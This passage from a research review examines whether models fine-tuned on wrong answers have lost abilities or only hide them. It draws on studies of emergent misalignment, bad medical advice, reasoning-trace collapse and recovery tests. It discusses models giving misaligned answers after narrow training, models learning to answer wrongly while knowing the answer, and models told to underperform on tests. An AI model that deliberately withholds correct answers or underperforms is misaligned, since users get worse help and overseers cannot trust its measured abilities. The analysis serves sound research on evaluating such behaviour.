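It is also unclear how much of the 22.6-point loss in mathematics comes from the wrong answers. Fine-tuning on correct solutions can lower GSM8K scores too, as Xie, Liu and Yao found. If the researchers applied the same exclusions to the controls, the +0.14 doesn't include the GSM8K scores of the mathematics controls. The wrong answers probably caused most of the loss, but without the control score they can't be assigned all of it.

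Training each model only once on each data set adds uncertainty. Averaging Ministral's thirteen runs would normally cancel much of the variation between runs. But the reported settings give one seed for everything, so all thirteen runs may have started from the same initial LoRA matrices, and an unlucky start could have affected them all. The paper also states in one place that each control had the same seed as its counterpart, and in another that the seeds differed.

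### Misaligned answers after harmless training

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies describing AI failures in human terms, such as deception or scheming, make stronger claims than their evidence supports, often because they haven't tested simpler explanations. For emergent misalignment, one simpler explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned earlier. This could weaken the model's reasoning or the safety training it received, without giving it any new harmful tendency. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some studies found little change on standard benchmarks, but think too few have tested a broad range of abilities.

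They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but strange data sets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one about scatological themes. Judges rated 5.88% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned after training on the first and 4.52% after training on the second. A researcher who finds a 6% misalignment rate after training on wrong answers therefore shouldn't assume that the wrongness caused it.

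This may seem to conflict with the EMERGE controls, whose average misalignment shift was slightly below zero (−0.023). The training data may explain the difference. The controls were fine-tuned on good answers to ordinary questions, while Gupta and colleagues chose text far from what a chat model normally writes. If so, fine-tuning on unusual text can produce some misaligned answers by itself, but fine-tuning on ordinary good answers doesn't. The two studies also used different models and test questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

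Gupta and colleagues present their result as a baseline for comparison and write that their criticism supports a more cautious reading of earlier findings but does not dismiss them. The experiment covers one small model and does not establish that lost capability caused the misaligned answers.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same outputs with different judge models and threshold rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Even the choice between a cutoff of "below 30" and "30 or below" can matter, because judges tend to give round numbers. Comparing a wrong-answer run with a harmless baseline is therefore useful only if the same judge scores both under the same rules.

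One recommendation is to report scores on benchmarks such as MMLU before and after fine-tuning. Comparing these scores would catch a general collapse in capability, but it can miss a very large change in what a model writes.

### Bad medical advice with unchanged exam scores

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. Three models trained this way with different seeds gave misaligned answers to 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6% of general questions, counting only coherent answers. The starting model's rate was below 1%.

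He then tested medical knowledge in two ways. Multiple-choice scores barely changed. Across these three models and fourteen others trained on edited versions of the data, the largest change from the starting model was 0.31 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.83 points on the clinical parts of MMLU. But when the models wrote answers to held-out medical questions, the three seeds' judged quality was between 35.8 and 40.0 out of 100, compared with 93.2 for the starting model. The seeds differed by only about 4 points, so variation between runs can't explain a fall of more than 50.

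The coherence cut-off removed few of the models' answers to the general questions. Epifano reports that counting all answers instead of only the coherent ones lowered the misalignment rate by at most 2.4 points. For a model with a rate of 28.5%, this means at least 91% of its answers were coherent. The medical questions were a separate test, but most of the bad answers to them were probably fluent too.

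These results are good evidence that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while it retains the knowledge needed to answer correctly. The low medical scores are expected from a model that had learned to give bad medical advice, and its exam scores suggest that it retained its medical knowledge. But a researcher who checked only MedQA or MMLU would have reported no capability loss, even though the model's medical advice had become much worse. The loss was very large if "capability" means the quality of the answers that users receive.

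Epifano also changed the training data to see what would reduce the damage. Each row in the table averages three seeds, and the last column shows the change in medical answer quality compared with the original mixture. He used a different judge for these comparisons, so the quality scores aren't on quite the same scale as those above.

| Change to the training data | Misaligned answers | Medical answer quality |
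|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | – |
| A quarter of the bad advice deleted | 26.8% | +4.5 |
| The same quarter corrected | 19.5% | +17.3 |
| Careful answers on unrelated subjects added | 22.7% | +3.3 |

Correcting a quarter of the bad advice improved both measures, as one would expect if incompetence had caused the misaligned answers. But correct medical answers could also improve medical advice and general behaviour independently, so we can't tell from this row which explanation is right.

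The last row shows more clearly that the model's general behaviour can improve without much improvement in its medical answers. The added answers were about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets, and all of the bad medical advice stayed in the data. Misaligned answers fell by a fifth, but medical quality rose by only 3.3 points, which doesn't count as a meaningful change under Epifano's test. The added examples may still have made the model more competent on other subjects, which he didn't measure.

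There is also evidence for the capability explanation. Epifano cites a study by Tagade and colleagues, who reversed emergent misalignment by training on correct advice, on MMLU questions, or on a task in which the model recognises its own writing. They found that the improvement in behaviour tracked the return of capability. This suggests that lost capability contributed to the misaligned answers, though the training could have restored capability and behaviour separately.

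A more direct test would be to ask the fine-tuned models and their controls ordinary factual questions outside the trained subject and have them write out their answers. Researchers could then use the same facts in the deception and sycophancy tests, and count a false answer as misaligned only if the model gave the right one when asked plainly. A model trained to give false answers everywhere might fail the plain questions despite knowing the facts, so researchers would also need a multiple-choice version of those questions.

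## Testing whether the ability is gone or only harder to reach

The bad advice from Epifano's models didn't show how much medical knowledge they had kept. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that, in general, accuracy measured at a single moment can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. It cites Kotha and colleagues, who restored lost abilities by changing the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues, who did so by training briefly on a few old examples. Both methods are recovery tests, which check whether a lost score can be regained.

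### Four states behind the same score

Suppose a test asks for the total price of 24 tickets at £17 each. The starting model correctly answers £408, but the fine-tuned model scores zero. At least four states of the fine-tuned model could produce that score.

If a fine-tuned model is marked wrong on 24 × 17, it may have lost the knowledge it needs to multiply reliably and written 348. Its answer format may be broken, so that it writes 408 without the marker the scoring program needs. It may have switched to a worse reasoning style, such as giving a total straight away instead of first working out 20 × 17 and 4 × 17. Or it may have learned a habit of answering wrongly and given another number even though it could produce 408.

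These states predict different results on further tests:

| State | Score on four-option questions | What should raise the score | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Towards 25% | Only teaching the material again | About as slow as in a model that never had the ability |
| Broken answer format | Near the original, if the test compares option probabilities | More lenient scoring of the same outputs | Fast, from a few examples of the format on any subject |
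| Worse reasoning style | Near the original, if the questions need little reasoning | Starting the answer in the old style | Fast, from examples of the old style on any subject |
| Habit of answering wrongly | Below 25%, and towards 0% if the habit is perfect | Correct answers, perhaps on other subjects | Fast, including on subjects the examples don't cover |

A model that always avoids answers it knows are right scores 0% only if it knows the answer to every question, because otherwise it would guess some correctly. A score near 25% doesn't settle whether the ability is gone, because models told to underperform may favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, as Cacioli found in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026).

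A real model can be in several of these states at once, so the practical question is usually how much of the loss each one explains.

### Losses that came from the answer format

The easiest recovery test is to change how questions are asked or answers are scored, which requires no training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried both on their Greek reasoning models and concluded that the models had retained almost everything they seemed to have forgotten.

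All 12 fine-tuned models the researchers compared had lost about 3.0 points on commonsense questions. When the researchers asked 300 of the same questions again but told the models to reply with only a letter, the loss became a 1.7-point gain. That gain is only five questions, and if a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong, its 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to 5.3 points. So the result is reasonable evidence against a 3-point loss of knowledge, but weak evidence that the models improved.

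The letter-only prompt also stopped the models from reasoning in writing, so the original loss could have come from worse written reasoning as well as from badly formatted answers. The prompt isn't suitable for every subject. On logic questions, it reduced even the starting model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

Another check is to score only the answers that contain the requested final line. The table shows the results for the released Qwen model, in percent.

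| | Mathematics | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, all answers | 92.9 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned model, all answers | 83.3 | 75.8 | 37.3 |
| Starting model, answers with the line | 96.0 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, answers with the line | 95.8 | 78.8 | 39.5 |

The gap shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.2 in mathematics, from 6.6 to 4.0 in commonsense, and from 5.3 to 3.2 in logic. The missing line therefore explains nearly all of the loss in mathematics but less than half of the loss in commonsense and in logic.

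This check probably makes the fine-tuned model look somewhat better than it is. That model omitted the line on 18% of the mathematics questions, which may have been harder than average, while the starting model omitted it on 3%. A fairer comparison would use only questions on which both models wrote the line. Marking a sample of the other answers by hand would be better still.

Format problems can also hide a loss. An early version of the scoring program treated the last option a model mentioned as its answer. If a model chose B and then explained why D was wrong, the program recorded D. This penalised the wordier starting model and gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test.

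### Losses that came with missing reasoning

Some models are trained to write a reasoning trace before every answer, and fine-tuning can stop them from doing so. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang fine-tuned four such models on chemistry answers that included a short explanation but no separate trace. They tested the models on 256 questions from each of several benchmarks, including GSM8K, and averaged the results over two seeds.

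Qwen3-8B ended with 80% accuracy on GSM8K, and only 60% of its outputs contained a valid trace. Outputs with a valid trace were right 98% of the time, which implies 53% accuracy for the rest. Valid traces account for 0.60 × 98 = 58.8 of the 80 points, leaving 21.2 points for the other 40% of outputs, and 21.2 / 0.40 = 53.

The model may still have been able to solve most of those other problems if it had reasoned first. But they could also have been harder, and it would have done worse on them even with a trace. Making the model begin a trace on every problem would distinguish between these explanations.

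Small changes to the training format greatly affected how often the models produced valid traces, even though the chemistry answers stayed the same. Some training examples began with an empty reasoning block, which taught Qwen3-8B to leave the block empty. When the researchers excluded this block from the training loss, the model kept a high rate of valid traces on GSM8K. A version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning kept valid traces on 100% of GSM8K problems when the training examples included the empty block, but only 58% when they did not. Such a formatting choice is unlikely to determine whether a model forgets arithmetic, so much of the loss probably came from a change in when the models reasoned.

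On the chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B stopped producing valid traces altogether, but its accuracy kept improving, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded.

### Training on another model's chat answers

A worse reasoning style is harder to detect than a missing trace, because the model still writes complete, readable solutions. In 2026, researchers studied this by fine-tuning "student" models on answers that "teacher" models had written to ordinary chat requests. They tested each student on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks.

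The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. Some did much worse on olympiad problems and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, although the size of the loss varied widely between pairs of models. The losses on MATH-500 were larger on the harder problems. MMLU answers were only a single token, so the damage appeared mainly where the students had to reason at length. With 200 questions, differences of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance if a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong.

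The students didn't seem to be copying bad mathematics. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference. Qwen students also lost accuracy after training on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers fitted a line relating the loss to the gap in ability between teacher and student. The line predicted a loss unless the teacher scored at least about 13 points higher than its student, but the fit depended mostly on the Llama models, which were weak at mathematics.

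Training on text to which a model assigns low probability may do more harm (see the section on control data), but here low probability also explained little of the damage. A teacher model's lists of three-digit numbers were less probable than its chat answers and did much less damage.

The most direct evidence that the ability survived comes from an experiment with two labels. The researchers trained student models on a mixture of the students' own answers and a teacher's, with "mode A" in the prompt for one kind and "mode B" for the other. At test time, accuracy fell with the teacher's label in the prompt but not with the student's. The weights were the same in both cases, so the training can't have erased the ability.

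The researchers then tried to restore the student's lost accuracy with a small amount of training on chat answers it had written before the fine-tuning. These answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests, but training on them usually restored the original accuracy quickly. This is a much stronger test of recovery than retraining on mathematics, because a few chat answers could hardly have taught a model to solve olympiad problems.

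Starting the student's solution with text from the student's original version also helped. To test whether the openings helped only by giving away part of the solution, the researchers gave the same openings to Llama models. The Llama models' scores improved much more slowly, so the openings must have done more than supply useful steps.

Recovery was not always complete. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students still recovered fully, but Llama-70B didn't. Sampling up to 64 solutions to each olympiad problem narrowed but did not close the gap between one student and its original version. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored some students but not others.

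An unusual writing style is not enough to cause a large loss. The researchers had models answer chat requests in the voice of a pirate and then trained them on those answers. This did little damage except on IFEval, which penalises unwanted changes in wording. The harm seems to come from training on another model's way of working through a problem.

None of the training answers were deliberately wrong. Researchers studying incorrect data could give the wrong-answer run and its control the same small set of the starting model's own chat answers, to see how much of the loss is a reversible change of style.

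### Reinforcement learning after corrupted training

Misra and colleagues reported the most dramatic recovery. They fine-tuned a model on each of their 361 clean or corrupted data sets, then trained each resulting model further with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely.

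Accuracy returned to about 60% whatever share of the examples had been corrupted. The clean run reached 60.71%, and the average at each level of corruption was at most half a point lower. The lowest score from a corrupted run was 58.9%, so the model that had fallen to 0.04% must have recovered almost completely. When the researchers skipped SFT and used reinforcement learning alone, the model reached only 35.00%. All scores are pass@2.

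But this doesn't prove that the corrupted models had kept the skill. The reinforcement-learning stage rewarded correct answers on the full, clean GSM8K training set of 7,473 problems, which are similar to those in the test. With eight solutions at each of 40,000 steps, a model made about 320,000 attempts, or 43 per problem. A model that had lost the skill could have relearned it during this stage and finished with the same score as one that had only stopped showing it.

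Reinforcement learning raised the clean run's accuracy from 43.61% to 60.71%. Models whose fine-tuning contained no GSM8K solutions did at least as well after reinforcement learning. One fine-tuned on eight nonsense sums reached 69.30%, and another fine-tuned on eight correct sums reached 60.93%. Reaching 60% is therefore weak evidence of what the corrupted solutions had done to a model.

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the layout of a solution and that reinforcement learning then develops the reasoning. Their results fit this explanation well, and so does the near-zero correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. But that correlation also means that the final accuracy is a poor measure of the damage from fine-tuning.

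The model trained without SFT also has the skill. With 32 attempts per problem, it found a correct answer to 80.1% of the test problems, and the other models scored less than 10 points higher. Its 35% score with two attempts therefore mostly reflects how seldom it produced a correct answer in the required form, even on problems it could sometimes solve.

The speed of recovery would be more informative than these final scores, because Misra and colleagues trained until accuracy levelled off, by which time most differences between the models had disappeared. If a heavily corrupted model caught up with the clean one within a few hundred steps, it would be unlikely to have relearned arithmetic from scratch.

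### Two earlier retraining experiments

In 2024, Cho restored most of the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 model's score by retraining it on correct answers, but the model still scored lower than one trained on correct answers from the start.

The remaining gap could be a permanent loss. It could also come from the extra training, because the repaired model had two rounds of fine-tuning and the control had only one. A control trained twice on correct answers would help separate these explanations.

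The partial recovery is also hard to interpret, because retraining on correct answers can teach a model new facts as well as stop it from answering incorrectly. Recovery would be the strongest evidence of hidden knowledge in subjects such as law and history, which MMLU covers but Cho's training questions mostly don't. Retraining couldn't have supplied those facts, so a recovery there would mean the model still had them.

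*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) included a comparison that Cho's experiment lacked. The researchers trained small models to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one. The researchers call such an added step a "wrapper" because it changes the output while leaving the original ability in place.

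They found several signs of wrappers. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a*s. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, could often still recover the number of *a*s.

Then the researchers retrained the models to count *a* and measured how long it took. Models that had learned to count both letters well during pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps. Those that had seen very little counting of *b* took about 3,000. A control that had never learned to count *a* took 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the higher of two learning rates. All of them could eventually do the task, so final accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

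A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table compares this control with two models that wrote equally few twists before retraining.

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
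|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, but the percentages are imprecise. Nearly every percentage that Jain and colleagues report for this experiment is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. If so, 56% and 31% are nine stories and five, a difference that could easily be chance. The training loss is better evidence of faster relearning, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control.

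The experiment used small models on narrow tasks, and none had been trained on wrong answers. It is most useful as a design for recovery tests, because it compares a model whose ability may only be hidden with one that never had the ability.

### Designing a recovery test

Recovery data should not be able to teach the tested ability. For a model that has lost accuracy in mathematics, ordinary chat answers written by the starting model are a good choice. If the suspected problem is format, a few correctly formatted answers about another subject should be enough. A researcher who suspects that the model has learned a habit of answering wrongly could train it on correct geography answers and test it on medicine.

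The amount of data needed to recover the ability matters too. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that a model whose knowledge is intact often needs only 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes through them, whereas true forgetting requires extensive retraining. This is a useful starting point, but 100 examples on the tested subject could still teach the model something, and the number needed will depend on the model and the learning rate.

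The starting model and the correct-answer control need the same recovery training as the wrong-answer run. In the earlier invented example, the model fell from 70% to 62%, and the control scored 66%. The table shows two ways recovery training could raise the model to 68%.

| | Before recovery training | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Correct-answer control | 66% | 69% | 72% |
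| Wrong-answer run | 62% | 68% | 68% |

In case A, the loss relative to the starting model shrinks from 8 points to 2, and the error effect shrinks from −4 to −1, so most of the loss was reversible. In case B, every model gains 6 points, so both gaps stay the same. The extra training was useful in general but reversed none of the loss specific to the wrong-answer run. A researcher who tested only that run couldn't tell the two cases apart.

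The researcher needs to estimate how much the gap between two models changes, which takes more questions than a single before-and-after comparison. If a tenth of each model's answers switch between correct and incorrect during recovery training, and the two models' switches are independent, the variance of the change in the gap is about 0.2 per question. By Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point recovery then requires about 440 questions, and a 3-point recovery requires about 1,740. These figures leave out training variance, so the researcher should repeat both stages with several seeds and choose the stopping point in advance.

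When the recovery method is reinforcement learning, another control is to train with random rewards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this when they repaired the answer format of their Greek model. Rewarding correct answers cut the share of responses missing an answer line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards made almost no difference. The improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers and not just from more training.

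Testing at several early points, such as after 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples, shows how quickly the model relearns. The ideal comparison is a model that never had the ability, but few researchers can pretrain a large language model without arithmetic. For factual knowledge, they can instead teach the wrong-answer model some facts that the starting model knew and some that it didn't, and compare how quickly it learns each group. Facts that the starting model knew may be easier to learn anyway, so the groups should be similar in subject, length and how often the facts appear in ordinary text.

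If unrelated data quickly restores the ability, that is strong evidence that it was still there. Failing to restore it is much weaker evidence that it was gone, because the researcher may have tried the wrong method. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave one of the Greek models 1,000 Greek questions and told it to reason in English, and it never did. But when the questions were in English, it reasoned in English 99.3% of the time.
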